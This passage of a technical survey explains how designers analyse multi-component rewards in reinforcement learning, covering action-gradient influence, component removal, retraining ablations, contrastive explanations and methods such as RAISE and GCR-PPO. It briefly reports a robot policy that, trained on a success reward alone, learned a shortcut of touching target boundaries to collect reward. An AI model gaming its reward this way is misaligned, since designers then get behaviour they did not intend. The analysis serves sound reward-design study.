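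Predicted values also fail to reveal the deterrent if the report covers only the actions the robot takes, because the correct prediction for the falling penalty is zero along the whole path of a robot that never falls. An action gradient can reveal the penalty when the robot passes close to the edge, where a small change in torque raises the risk of a fall. If the robot keeps a wide margin, the gradient may be close to zero too. Gradients also don't show whether the agent earns any of the reward. In the obstacle course diagnosis, returns and predicted values showed that the robot wasn't moving, and influence pointed to the penalty, so a good report would include all three.

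*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) uses gradients to study a language model trained to write summaries. It splits the policy's training gradient into parts for the reward, for a penalty on drifting from the original model, and for the algorithm's limit on large updates, then estimates how much each part suppressed emotional words. The method attributes changes in the policy during training to these parts, but it doesn't explain the choice of an action in one state or revise the reward.

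Reward-design systems rarely use action gradients, and one reason is practical. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains agents with versions of PPO on three of its four groups of tasks, and PPO normally has no Q-function to differentiate. To report influence, a system would have to fit component Q-functions to the finished policy, as Patel and colleagues did for network controllers, and repeat this for every candidate reward.

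It is also unclear how much component feedback helps. The benchmark added 30 design choices, one at a time, to existing systems and measured the effect on nine tasks with five runs each. Only four choices clearly improved the results, and neither of the two that added component feedback was among them. This suggests that reward statistics may not help much, but the benchmark didn't test influence as feedback. Summarising the feedback was one of the four choices that helped, so a test of influence should probably give the language model a short table of average and peak shares instead of a full log.

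## Checking influence by removing a component

Influence measures how strongly a component pulls on the chosen action, but a designer often wants to know what the agent would do if the component weren't there. There are three ways to check, in order of cost:

| Check | What stays fixed | What it shows | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the composite Q-function without the component | All learned Q-functions, and the policy after the current action | How this one action would change | None |
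| Set the weight to zero in a policy that takes the weights as an input | The network, trained on many sets of weights | How the same network acts under the reduced reward | One longer run |
| Retrain without the component | The task and the algorithm | What a new agent learns | Several runs per component |

Each check lets more of the agent's behaviour change than the one above it, so the answers can differ.

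### Finding the best action without the component

The first check computes the effect of removing a component directly instead of approximating it with a small step. It evaluates the composite Q-function at many actions in one state and picks the action with the highest value. It then subtracts $w_iQ_i$ from every value and picks again. For the Hopper, a grid with 21 values per torque contains 9261 actions, which the critic can evaluate in one batch.

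For robots with many joints, the grid becomes too large to search, so the program can use gradient ascent from several starting actions, keeping every action within its limits. It should use the same starting points to search for both best actions. If it uses the policy's own action instead of the first best action, the distance between the two actions also includes the policy's error.

*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) presents Q3C, an algorithm whose Q-function is structured to make the best continuous action easy to find. This would speed up the search for the best action under the full reward, but subtracting a component could destroy the structure.

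The removal effect can be large even when influence is tiny. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left, by steering to −0.5, or on the right, by steering to 0.5. Progress and safety together give 10.000 on the left and 10.005 on the right, and comfort adds 0.010 on the left, so the car goes left. Without comfort it goes right, so the steering moves by 1, although comfort's slope may be close to zero at both actions. Recording the difference in value along with the distance helps. Here, the other components gain only 0.005 from the switch, so the car had almost no reason to prefer either side.

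### How curvature turns a slope into a distance

If the best action moves smoothly instead of jumping, the distance it moves depends on the curvature of the Q-function. MacGlashan and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from the condition for a maximum.

Let $a^*$ be the action that maximises the composite Q-function $Q=\sum_j w_jQ_j$ in some state, and suppose it lies inside the action limits. The gradient of $Q$ is then zero at $a^*$. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $Q$ there, and suppose that $Q$ curves downwards in every direction. If the weight $w_i$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, the new best action $a^*+\Delta$ has to satisfy

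$$\nabla Q(a^*+\Delta)+\delta\,\nabla Q_i(a^*+\Delta)=0 .$$

To first order, the left side is $H\Delta+\delta\nabla Q_i(a^*)$, so

$$\Delta\approx-\delta\,H^{-1}\nabla Q_i(a^*).$$

The action therefore moves by $-H^{-1}\nabla Q_i$ per unit of weight. It moves further when the component is steeper and less when the composite Q-function is more sharply curved.

Removing the component entirely is a large change, so the curvature has to be that of the function that remains, $Q_{\neg i}=Q-w_iQ_i$. At $a^*$, its gradient is $-w_i\nabla Q_i$ and its matrix of second derivatives is $H_{\neg i}=H-w_iH_i$, where $H_i$ is the matrix for $Q_i$. Newton's method finds a maximum by fitting a quadratic function to the gradient and curvature at one point, then jumping to the top of the quadratic. Here the jump is

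$$\Delta_{\neg i}=w_i\,H_{\neg i}^{-1}\,\nabla Q_i(a^*).$$

This Newton step is exact if $Q_{\neg i}$ is quadratic, curves downward in every direction, and has its peak within the action limits. Otherwise, it is an estimate, and it can't detect a second peak like the one on the other side of the obstacle.

In more than one dimension, curvature can also change the direction of the move. Suppose a component has a weighted gradient of (2, 2) in steering and throttle, and the remaining components have a curvature of −20 in steering and −2 in throttle, with no interaction between the two. Removing the component changes the steering by −0.1 and the throttle by −1, a tenfold difference even though the component's gradient is the same in both.

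### Equal influence, unequal effects

A one-dimensional example with two components shows how much influence can miss. Let both weights be 1, and let

$$Q_1(a)=-4(a-1)^2,\qquad Q_2(a)=-(a+1)^2 .$$

The first component is highest at $a=1$ and the second at $a=-1$. The slope of their sum is $-8(a-1)-2(a+1)=6-10a$, so the best action is $a=0.6$. At that action, the components' slopes are +3.2 and −3.2, and each component has a fractional influence of 50%.

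| | Removing $Q_1$ | Removing $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the removed component at 0.6 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Fractional influence | 50% | 50% |
| Curvature of what remains | −2 | −8 |
| New best action | −1 | 1 |
| Change in the action | −1.6 | +0.4 |

Removing $Q_1$ moves the action four times as far as removing $Q_2$. The Newton step gives both shifts exactly because the functions are quadratic: 3.2/(−2) = −1.6 and −3.2/(−8) = 0.4. Using the curvature of the full sum, −10, would wrongly give shifts of equal size, −0.32 and +0.32.

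The large effect of $Q_1$ appears only when most of its weight is removed. With weight $w_1$ on the first component, the best action is $(4w_1-1)/(4w_1+1)$. Halving the weight from 1 moves the action from 0.6 to 0.33, and removing the other half moves it to −1. A designer who tried only small changes in the weight would see little of this effect.

A ReLU critic is piecewise linear in the action, so automatic differentiation gives second derivatives of zero almost everywhere and the Newton step is undefined. One way to estimate the curvature is to evaluate the critic at a few hundred actions around the policy's choice and fit a quadratic, which has ten coefficients for three torques. For a robot as simple as the Hopper, searching the grid is easier.

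### Why no share can exceed 50% at a maximum

The equal slopes in the example are no coincidence. At an interior maximum the composite gradient is zero, so with $v_j=w_j\nabla Q_j$,

$$v_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j .$$

The length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|v_i\|\le\sum_{j\neq i}\|v_j\| .$$

Adding $\|v_i\|$ to both sides gives $2\|v_i\|\le\sum_j\|v_j\|$. Component $i$ therefore has at most half of the total influence, however many components there are. It reaches 50% when all the other non-zero gradients point directly against it. The paper by MacGlashan and colleagues doesn't include this proof, but the bound affects how to read their plots. For an agent at a maximum, a share of 50% is the highest possible, and it doesn't mean that the component controls half of the action.

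The same inequality shows how far an agent must be from an interior maximum. If the composite gradient $v$ isn't zero, then

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\sum_j\|v_j\|}\ \ge\ 2\hat I_i-1 .$$

If a component has a share of 80%, the composite gradient must be at least 60% of the combined length of all the component gradients. As training brings the policy closer to the best action, the composite gradient shrinks relative to that total, so the component's share has to fall towards 50% or below, even if the component matters as much as before. A falling share during training may therefore reflect only that the policy has improved.

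### Why trained policies depart from the limit

Shares above 50% do occur in trained agents, for several reasons.

When the best action lies at a limit of the allowed range, removing a component that has influence may not change the action. Suppose $a$ runs from −1 to 1, with $Q_1=5a$ and $Q_2=-a^2$. The sum is still rising at $a=1$, so that is the best action allowed. The slopes there are 5 and −2, which give influence shares of 71% and 29%. Removing $Q_1$ moves the best action to 0, but removing $Q_2$ leaves it at 1.

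In soft actor-critic, the entropy bonus also pulls the average action towards the middle of the range, because tanh squeezes actions together near the limits. The policy then settles on an action where the designer's components balance this pull as well as one another. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) adds that the bonus usually starts high when the algorithm tunes it automatically. It may become small later, but by then it may have affected training irreversibly.

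Randomness matters even without the bonus, because training optimises the policy's average over sampled actions, while influence is measured at one action. Suppose a crash penalty is flat up to a steering value of 0.3 and gets steeply worse beyond it, while progress improves steadily towards the right. A policy that samples its steering might keep the mean at 0.1 so that few samples exceed 0.3. At 0.1 the penalty has no slope and progress has nearly all the influence, although the penalty keeps the car from steering further right. Averaging each component's gradient vectors over sampled actions would include the few steep slopes beyond 0.3, and the components' averages should come much closer to cancelling.

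Training may stop before the policy converges. Even a fully trained policy may balance the gradients across states without making each one zero, because a single network chooses the actions in every state, and a change that improves the action in one state can worsen it in another. With a ReLU critic, the maximum may also lie on an edge between two linear pieces, where automatic differentiation returns the nonzero slope of one piece.

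### Recovering the weights from the cancellation

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same cancellation for a different purpose. It starts from recorded behaviour and tries to find the reward that explains it. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, take an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known components with unknown weights $\omega_i$. Let $J_i$ be the expected discounted sum of component $i$ under the expert's policy, and let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters. If the policy is optimal, no small change to $\theta$ can raise the total, so

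$$\sum_i\omega_i\,\nabla_\theta J_i=0 .$$

The method estimates each gradient from the expert's recorded behaviour and solves for the weights. Setting every weight to zero or doubling a correct solution would also satisfy the equation, so Pirotta and Restelli require non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the two-component example, with the action itself as the only parameter, the equation is $3.2\,\omega_1-3.2\,\omega_2=0$. The solution gives each component a weight of 0.5, which matches the true weights apart from their scale. The weights are equal even though the removal effects differ by a factor of four.

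Their gradients are taken with respect to the policy's parameters, not its actions. For a deterministic policy, the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta J_i$ as the sum of component $i$'s action gradients over all the states the agent visits, each multiplied by how the parameters change the action there. If the weighted action gradients cancel in every state, so do the parameter gradients. The reverse doesn't follow, because an excess in one state can offset a shortfall in another.

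Pirotta and Restelli tested the method on standard linear-quadratic control problems for which they knew the true weights. The error shrank with more recorded episodes, but the quality of the gradient estimates mattered more than the amount of data. In the two-dimensional problem, a noisy estimator with 1000 episodes did worse than a less noisy one with 10. Solving for the weights directly took under two seconds on the five-dimensional problem with 1000 episodes, while an iterative search took between four minutes and an hour.

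The method also has a proven error bound, but the bound becomes useless when the component gradients are nearly parallel, even if each gradient is quite accurate. If the expert isn't optimal, the method returns the weights that make the remaining gradient as small as possible, and these weights are reliable only if that gradient is in fact small.

A designer who already knows the weights could use this calculation to test the agent. If the recovered weights are far from the real ones, either the policy hasn't reached a maximum of the designer's reward or the gradient estimates are poor. For an agent that is still learning, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) doesn't assume that the weighted gradients cancel. It looks for the weights that make the combined gradient best explain each recorded change in the policy's parameters.

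Cancellation usually leaves many candidate rewards, so first derivatives alone aren't enough to identify the reward, just as they weren't enough to predict the effect of removing a component. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli use second derivatives to choose the candidate that most heavily penalises deviation from the expert's policy.

### Masking a component in a card game

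Removing a component is simpler when an agent has discrete actions, because it can compare every action. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained agents to play Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. Each agent learns separate Q-values for winning, lying successfully, catching other players' lies, and baiting them into false accusations. A list of weights, called the strategy mask, determines how much each Q-value counts when the agent picks an action. The designer can set the mask before training, change it afterwards, or both.

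In the main experiment, only winning counted during training, though the agent still learned to predict the other three rewards. Keane and colleagues then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and ran 5000 games at each setting. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies. Its win rate fell steadily as the weight rose, but with negative weights, the agent almost never lied and its win rate barely changed. Against harder opponents, the agent won less often overall, but the pattern was similar.

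Keane and colleagues also used recorded games to work out which actions the agent would have chosen under a different mask. This is the discrete version of the removal effect, since the past stays as it was and only one choice changes. In the 5000-game tests, the new mask applied to every choice, but the Q-values still described a future in which the agent played only to win. As Keane and colleagues point out, the agent can't adapt its policy to a mask applied after training. If the Q-values are exact, always taking the action with the highest Q-value under the new weights earns at least as much of the newly weighted reward as the old policy did, but it may still earn far less than a retrained agent would.

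Keane and colleagues also trained two agents from scratch for a million episodes each, one rewarded for winning and lying and the other for winning and catching lies (challenging). They report that each agent collected most of its reward from the two components it trained on. But their table reverses the lying and challenging figures, listing lying at 9.10% of the second agent's reward and challenging at 0.79%. The two column headings were probably swapped, since switching them back would make the table match the text.

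These two agents also faced different opponents, because each trained against its own earlier versions and players built to beat them. The second agent's opponents challenged often, which made lying risky even though the agent's reward contained no penalty for it. In a game like this, retraining with a different reward component also changes the opponents, so the difference in behaviour reflects both changes.

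### Policies that take the weights as an input

The second check needs a policy $\pi(a\,|\,s,w)$ that takes the component weights as input along with the state. Each training episode uses newly drawn weights, so the network learns to act under many different rewards. The designer can then compare the policy's actions in the same state under the usual weights and with $w_i=0$. Unlike the removal effect, this comparison reflects changes in later behaviour, because the weights stayed fixed throughout each training episode.

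In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) built such a policy for a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot that imitate recorded human movement. The policy takes seven weights, six for different aspects of matching the recording and one for smoothness. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. To check that the weights had an effect, they ran 32,768 episodes at each of three smoothness weights and found that the smoothness reward rose with its weight.

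They also used the policy to find out what each component did on the real robot, by changing the weights while the robot moved. For a double pirouette, the robot needed a high weight on matching velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and a high weight on smoothness towards the end. Tuning took about a day. With an ordinary policy, every change of weight would have required another training run. Their algorithm is a version of PPO without a Q-function, so this check also works for agents where a designer can't compute each component's influence.

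Setting one weight to zero in AMOR increases the other six, because the weights always add up to 1. If all seven start at 1/7, the remaining six become 1/6. The best policy depends on the ratios between them, which stay the same. Every component also includes the same survival bonus, so the bonus counts in full whatever the weights are. *PCHC* (2026), another method for humanoid robots, keeps all its task rewards on and lets the user vary only the other objectives. Neither policy can show what the robot would do without the rewards that are always on.

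A weight of exactly zero is also at the edge of the range used in training. AMOR draws its seven weights uniformly from all combinations that add up to 1. The chance that a given weight is below 0.01 is $1-0.99^6$, or about 6%, which is roughly 480 of the 8192 robots it simulates in parallel. Its policy therefore gets some training near zero, but a method that samples weights less evenly might provide none.

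Behaviour can also change abruptly as a component's weight is lowered. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that the best returns change continuously with the weights. Their proof covers only problems with a finite table of states, a particular non-linear way of combining the components, and weights that stay away from zero. A weighted sum has no such guarantee. If one route returns (10, 0) on two components and another returns (0, 8), the best choice switches as soon as the first weight falls below 4/9 of the total. Lowering the weight in steps and plotting the action at each step shows where the switch occurs.

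The greatest risk is that the network ignores the reward weights it receives. Both actions would then be the same, and the designer might conclude that the component has no effect. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) tests for this by comparing conditioned policies with a version that never receives the weights. A simple test is whether raising each weight raises the return of its own component, as Alegre and colleagues showed for smoothness. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which steers a humanoid this way, reports two common scores, the quality of the whole set of trade-offs and the average performance over sampled weights. A policy could score well on both and still act differently from one trained specifically without a component.

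The likely size of that difference is unclear. Alegre and colleagues found that ordinary PPO with fixed, equal weights learned faster and reached a somewhat higher total reward than AMOR, though neither had fully converged. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid policy with variable weights trained stably and was more robust than a fixed-weight policy with the same network and training length. The reward curves in that comparison used different weights, so their heights aren't directly comparable.

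### Retraining without the component

Only retraining shows what an agent would learn from the reduced reward. The fixed Q-functions can't predict this because they give the expected return from following the old policy after the current action, whereas a retrained agent can change its later actions too. Those changes can increase the return more after some current actions than after others, so they can also affect which action the agent chooses now.

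*PAC-ACT* (2026) starts with a robot policy learned from demonstrations and improves it using a reward for success and six other terms, including distance to the target, smoothness and force. One experiment removed all six terms and trained the robot on the success reward alone. The robot soon abandoned the demonstrated movement and learned a shortcut, touching several target boundaries directly to collect the reward. Like the spacecraft's faster route to its landing pad, the shortcut takes many coordinated actions, so Q-functions for the original policy couldn't have revealed it. Because the six terms were removed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them had prevented the shortcut.

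*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes an ablation, which removes one part and holds everything else fixed, from a sensitivity analysis, which varies a number such as a reward weight. Holding everything else fixed is difficult because removing a large component shrinks the total reward relative to the entropy bonus, so the new agent may act more randomly for that reason alone. Recording the policy's spread before and after the removal helps to catch this.

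Different measures of the effect can also give conflicting results. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) retrained a language model that uses software tools, leaving out each of five reward components in turn. Without the component for correct tool arguments, the model's score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark and rose on another. A robot's designer should decide in advance whether to measure the change in the robot's actions, in each component's return, or in how often the robot falls.

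Two agents trained on the same reward also differ, because they start from different random seeds. If two Hoppers trained on the full reward choose torques that differ by 0.5 on average, and a Hopper trained without the control cost differs from them by 0.55, removing the control cost explains very little of that difference. The comparison therefore needs several agents for each version of the reward, and the distances between agents trained on the same version. All the agents should act on the same states, drawn from the episodes of both versions.

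With few runs, a statistical test may miss a real effect of removing a component. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to invent learning algorithms, removed parts of its method and compared eight pairs of results with a standard rank test. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the paper warns that the test has little power with only eight pairs. The smallest p-value the test can produce with $n$ pairs is $2/2^n$, which is 0.008 for eight pairs. For five pairs it is 0.063, so the result could not reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if all five differences were in the same direction.

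Retraining can use ordinary SAC because it doesn't require component critics. On the obstacle course, training ten agents with the full reward and ten with each of the four components removed takes 50 runs. At the speed MacGlashan and colleagues measured for SAC, all 50 runs of a million steps each would take about 80 hours on one machine. It makes sense to start with the components for which influence and the removal effect disagree.

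MacGlashan and colleagues don't compare influence with the results of retraining, and no later paper seems to have done so. Their closest experiment tested one component's effect on learning by reducing the falling penalty early in training. *D'BEAST* (2026), which traces the decisions of driving agents to bad experiences in their training data, mentions both studies that compare policies trained on different rewards and work by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, who train a predictor of influence for each source of reward. Lunar Lander would be a good place to compare the two methods. Training ten agents on the full reward and ten without each of its nine components would take a hundred runs, and would show whether the components with the most influence are also the ones whose removal changes the agent most.

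## Comparing two actions and splitting the policy update

Retraining takes many runs, and a designer often has a narrower question, such as why the agent took one action rather than some other. Component Q-functions can answer it without further training. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract each component's value for the alternative action $b$ from its value for the chosen action $a$:

$$\Delta_i(s,a,b)=Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,b).$$

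If the components are weighted, each difference must be multiplied by its component's weight. Unlike influences, these contrastive differences have signs, and they add up exactly to the gap between the two composite Q-values.

The slides by MacGlashan and colleagues have one action worth 243.7 and another worth 239.3. Suppose the agent is the two-legged robot on the obstacle course, standing in front of a pit. The first action is a careful step, the second is a lunge, and the components have these invented values:

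| Component | Careful step | Lunge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward progress | 271.7 | 276.2 | −4.5 |
| Falling penalty | −6.0 | −10.0 | +4.0 |
| Motor penalty | −20.0 | −23.0 | +3.0 |
| Head steadiness | −2.0 | −3.9 | +1.9 |
| Total | 243.7 | 239.3 | +4.4 |

The robot gives up some forward progress for a lower risk of falling, less motor use and a steadier head.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

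With ten or more components, a full list of differences is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of favourable components that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. They add up the unfavourable differences, which total 4.5 in this example, and then add the favourable ones from largest to smallest until their sum is greater. The falling penalty contributes only 4.0, but adding the motor penalty brings the sum to 7.0. These two components are enough to justify the careful step, so the explanation leaves out head steadiness.

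A second set shows why the first can't be smaller. Without its smallest member, the first set would sum to 4.0. The second set is the smallest group of unfavourable components whose total exceeds 4.0, which here is forward progress alone. If every component favours the chosen action, both sets are empty.

A small change in one difference can change the set. If the forward difference were −3.9 instead of −4.5, the falling penalty alone would be enough. The set also depends on how the designer divides the reward. Splitting the motor penalty into four equal parts of 0.75 would make head steadiness the second-largest favourable component. The explanation would then consist of the falling penalty and head steadiness, although the robot and its total reward would be the same. It is safer to report the full list of differences alongside the set.

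Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the method on Lunar Lander. When the agent fired its main engine near the landing pad instead of doing nothing, the shaping rewards for velocity and distance to the pad explained the choice, not the crash penalty as they had expected. Most other decisions they examined had similar explanations. MacGlashan and colleagues later found that the position, angle and velocity rewards had a large influence in the same task, using a different algorithm and action gradients. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of either method.

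### Choosing the alternative action

In the version of Lunar Lander that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, the agent has four actions, so a designer can compare the chosen action with each of the other three. A robot with continuous torques has infinitely many alternatives, and the explanation depends on which alternative the designer picks for the comparison.

One method compares the chosen action with the action that has the highest value for each component. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* does this for a robot arm that picks up objects according to their colour and shape. In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube with a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516. The best object for shape alone was a red cube, with values of 0.017 and 0.745. The differences are +0.540 for colour and −0.229 for shape, so colour decided the choice. The paper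 gives the shape difference as −0.279, and in a second comparison it gives −0.09 instead of +0.09. Both errors can be caught by checking that the differences add up to the difference between the two actions' total values.

The same paper argues that comparing small movements is ambiguous. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, moving left could be the start of reaching for any of them. The paper therefore compares whole movements, such as grasping at a particular point. Another remedy, used in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025), is to split the agent's expected outcomes by future time step, for rejected actions as well as chosen ones. For the walking robot, this could show whether the careful step helps immediately or only after the pit.

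An algorithm can also search for the alternative. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, start from a recorded run and look for a sequence of actions $a'_t$ that earns more reward while staying close to the original. Their distance is

$$D=\sum_t\frac{|a_t-a'_t|}{|a_t|+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They train a new policy on the original reward minus a multiple of this distance. In their example of one hour of diabetes treatment, a different series of insulin doses raises the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13.

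This search is most useful for finding an agent's mistakes, because no sequence is better than an optimal agent's. The distance suits insulin doses better than torques. With $\delta=0.01$, changing a torque by 0.1 adds 10 to the distance if the original torque was zero, but only 0.1 if it was at its limit. Dong and colleagues don't split the reward, but a designer could record each component in both runs and compare its sums.

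To examine one component, we can set $b$ to the action that would be best without it, the same action used to compute the removal effect. If $a$ really maximises the composite Q-function, that component always favours $a$ over $b$, by at least as much as the other components combined favour $b$.

If $b$ is close to $a$, the contrastive difference is approximately the component's action gradient times the displacement:

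$$Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,b)\approx\nabla_aQ_i(s,a)\cdot(a-b).$$

In the car example, the weighted gradients in steering and throttle were (3, 4) for progress, (−3, −3) for the crash penalty and (0.1, 0) for comfort. The differences are +0.4, −0.3 and 0 when the alternative action has 0.1 less throttle, and +0.3, −0.3 and +0.01 when it steers 0.1 further left. To this approximation, a component's influence is its largest difference over all alternatives at a distance of $\lambda$. Each component reaches its maximum in its own direction, so a list of influences doesn't describe any single comparison.

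The alternative $b$ can also be too close to the chosen action. At an interior maximum, halving the distance between the two actions roughly halves the component differences but cuts the gap between the totals to about a quarter. When $b$ is very close, the favourable and unfavourable differences therefore almost cancel, and the minimal explanation has to include every favourable component whose difference is at least as large as the gap. The comparison is more informative when $b$ is far enough away for the gap to exceed the critic's likely error, but still among the actions the agent has tried.

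### Comparing actions under a worst-case disturbance

Some agents learn to be cautious because something may interfere with their actions. *RAISE* adapts contrastive differences to such agents. During training, an adversary network chooses a second action $a_A$, and the environment executes a mixture of the two:

$$m(a,a_A)=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,a_A,\qquad \alpha=0.1.$$

The agent tries to maximise the sum of the component Q-functions and the adversary tries to minimise it. All the component critics use the same pair of next actions in their training targets. *RAISE* proves, for problems small enough to store in a table, that the sum of the component values converges to the correct robust value. It doesn't prove that the individual component values converge, although the explanations depend on them. Juozapaitis and colleagues had proved convergence for each component, but in a setting without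 an adversary.

To compare $a$ with $b$, *RAISE* applies the adversary's action to both and divides each difference by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{Q_i(s,m(a,a_A))-Q_i(s,m(b,a_A))}{\sum_j\big|Q_j(s,m(a,a_A))-Q_j(s,m(b,a_A))\big|}.$$

If we ignore the disturbance, the normalised differences for the walking robot would be −0.34 for forward progress, +0.30 for falling, +0.22 for the motors and +0.14 for the head. Like fractional influence, these numbers do not show the overall size, so a near tie can look like a clear preference.

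*RAISE* first checked that the extra critics didn't make the agent less robust. It tested the agent on three simulated robots, including the Hopper, under 121 combinations of mass and friction. The agent did about as well as a robust agent with a single critic, and both did better than ordinary DDPG. The test scores are probably too high for all three agents, because *RAISE* used the same 121 combinations to choose which saved version of each policy to test.

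The explanations were easiest to judge in Cliffworld, where a point mass has to reach a goal between two cliffs. It receives 20 for reaching the goal, loses 150 for falling, and gets a penalty at each step that depends on its distance from the goal. The DDPG agent moves along the edge of the cliff, while the robust agent stays away from it. *RAISE* took five states from their paths and compared the robust agent's action in each state with the one DDPG would take. It then repeated the comparison with the same critics but no disturbance.

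| State | Main reason with the disturbance | Main reason without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cliff (+0.92) | Cliff |
| Midway, DDPG's path | Goal (+0.66), with cliff at −0.27 | Goal |
| Midway, robust path | Goal, with all three components positive | Cliff |
| Near the goal, DDPG's path | Goal (+0.75), with cliff at −0.14 | None, all components negative |
| Near the goal, robust path | Cliff and goal positive, distance at −0.04 | None, all components negative |

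The explanation changed in three of the five states. In two of them, every component favoured the DDPG action once the disturbance was gone, so no component could justify the robust one. *RAISE* concludes that explanations of a robust agent have to include the adversary, which is reasonable because the agent trained against it. But the disturbance moves each action only a tenth of the way towards the adversary's, and a reversal after such a small shift could also mean that the two actions were nearly tied. The normalised differences can't show whether they were.

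Near ties were common. *RAISE* ran the robust policy with up to half of each action replaced by random noise. In 35–45% of the states it visited, the critics gave the DDPG action the higher total, and *RAISE* returned "none" instead of an explanation. Of these cases, 70–85% were near ties, which *RAISE* defines as component differences that add up to at most 5% of the size of the component values. In the rest, roughly 5–14% of all states, the critics gave the DDPG action a clearly higher total than the robust agent's own action.

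*RAISE* attributes the failures to unfamiliar states and errors in the critics. Another possible cause is that both actions are compared under the same disturbance, which is the worst case for $a$ but not necessarily for $b$. Suppose an executed action $m$ is worth $-m^2$, and the adversary can shift any action by 0.1 in either direction. The most robust choice is then $a=0$. If the adversary shifts it to 0.1, the same shift moves the alternative $b=-0.11$ to −0.01, so $b$ looks better than $a$. But the worst shift for $b$ is in the other direction, to −0.21. Computing a separate worst case for each action would avoid this error, but the differences between the actions would then include the effect of changing the disturbance.

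*RAISE* also ran a stronger test, using alternative actions for which the right answer was clear in advance. It kept the robust agent's horizontal force and set the vertical force to full strength, either towards the cliff or away from it. Directly above the cliff, the cliff component was the main reason against the push towards it in 61.9% of the states that had an explanation, compared with 16.7% for the push away. Above the goal, the goal component was always the main reason against moving away.

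In the Hopper test, *RAISE* doubled the robot's mass, which made the DDPG policy fall while the robust policy kept its balance. Just before the falls, the normalised difference over five starting states averaged 0.78 (standard deviation 0.14) for the survival bonus and −0.04 (standard deviation 0.25) for the control cost. It was close to zero for forward progress. *RAISE* describes this as giving up energy efficiency to survive.

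The numbers support the part about survival better than the part about energy. The absolute values add up to 1 in every trial, so the control cost must have averaged about 0.22 in size. Its mean of −0.04 implies that it favoured the robust action in some trials and the DDPG action in others. Both parts are also weakened because the critics had trained on a robot of normal mass. The Hopper's state doesn't include its mass, so the critics' values predict what would happen to that robot, not the heavier one.

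### Component advantages and gradients in PPO

Contrastive differences need a value for an action the agent didn't take, which PPO's state-value critic can't provide. In GCR-PPO, Munn and colleagues instead use a critic with one output per component to compute, at each time step,

$$\delta_t^{(i)}=r_t^{(i)}+\gamma V_i(s_{t+1})-V_i(s_t),$$

where $V_i$ is the expected discounted sum of component $i$ from a state onwards. Suppose a Hopper earns 2.8 for forward progress while its predicted forward value rises from 280 to 281. With $\gamma=0.99$, the result is +0.99. If the survival bonus pays 1 while its predicted value falls from 95 to 93, the result is −1.93. The step went better than expected for speed and worse for safety.

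The component advantage adds the results from later steps, with weights that shrink over time. With an accurate critic, its expected value is

$$A_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi}\big[Q_i(s,b)\big].$$

This is a contrastive difference in which the alternative is the average over the policy's own actions. It avoids having to choose $b$, but it is noisy because it comes from a single run.

PPO uses the advantages to change the policy's parameters $\theta$. Each component has its own gradient,

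$$g_i=\mathbb E\big[A_i(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

which is the direction in which that component alone would change the network. At the start of an update, these gradients add up to the ordinary PPO gradient if all the advantages share one scale.

The sum is no longer exact once the policy has moved, because PPO clips its updates. PPO typically stops making an action more likely once the action's probability has risen by 20%. Suppose the probability has risen by 30%, and the action has advantages of +2 and −1 on two components. The total is +1, so ordinary PPO makes no update for that action. Munn and colleagues clip each component separately, which removes the update from the +2 but keeps the one from the −1, so the action becomes less likely.

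Two components conflict when the angle between their gradients is more than 90 degrees. GCR-PPO sorts the components into task rewards, such as running speed, and regularisers, such as energy penalties. If a regulariser conflicts with a task reward, GCR-PPO removes the conflicting part of the regulariser's gradient:

$$g_{\text{reg}}\leftarrow g_{\text{reg}}-\frac{g_{\text{reg}}\cdot g_{\text{task}}}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{task}}.$$

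If the task gradient is (2, 0) and the regulariser's gradient is (−1, 1), GCR-PPO changes the regulariser's gradient to (0, 1). The total update is then (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). When two task rewards or two regularisers conflict, GCR-PPO adjusts both of their gradients.

Munn and colleagues counted the conflicting pairs throughout training on 13 robot tasks. The average ranged from 0.15 for a quadcopter to 30.71 for a task in which the humanoid robot Digit has to walk and handle objects. Using ten runs per task, they found that GCR-PPO earned a higher final reward than ordinary PPO on 10 of the 13 tasks. The improvement tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts (rank correlation 0.736).

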